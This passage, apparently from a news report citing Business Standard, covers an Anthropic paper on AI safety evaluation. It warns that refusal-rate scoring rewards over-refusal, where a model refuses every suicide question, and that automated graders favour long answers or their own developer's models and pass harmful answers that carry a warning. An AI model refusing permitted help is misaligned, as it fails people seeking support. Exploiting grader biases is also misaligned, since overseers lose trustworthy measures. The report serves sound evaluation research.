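The paper also warns that scoring models by refusal rate can reward over-refusal. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but fail people who need support.

According to Business Standard, Anthropic notes that automated graders may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer, or rate a harmful answer as safe because it also contains a warning. Anthropic recommends comparing their ratings with those of human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty.
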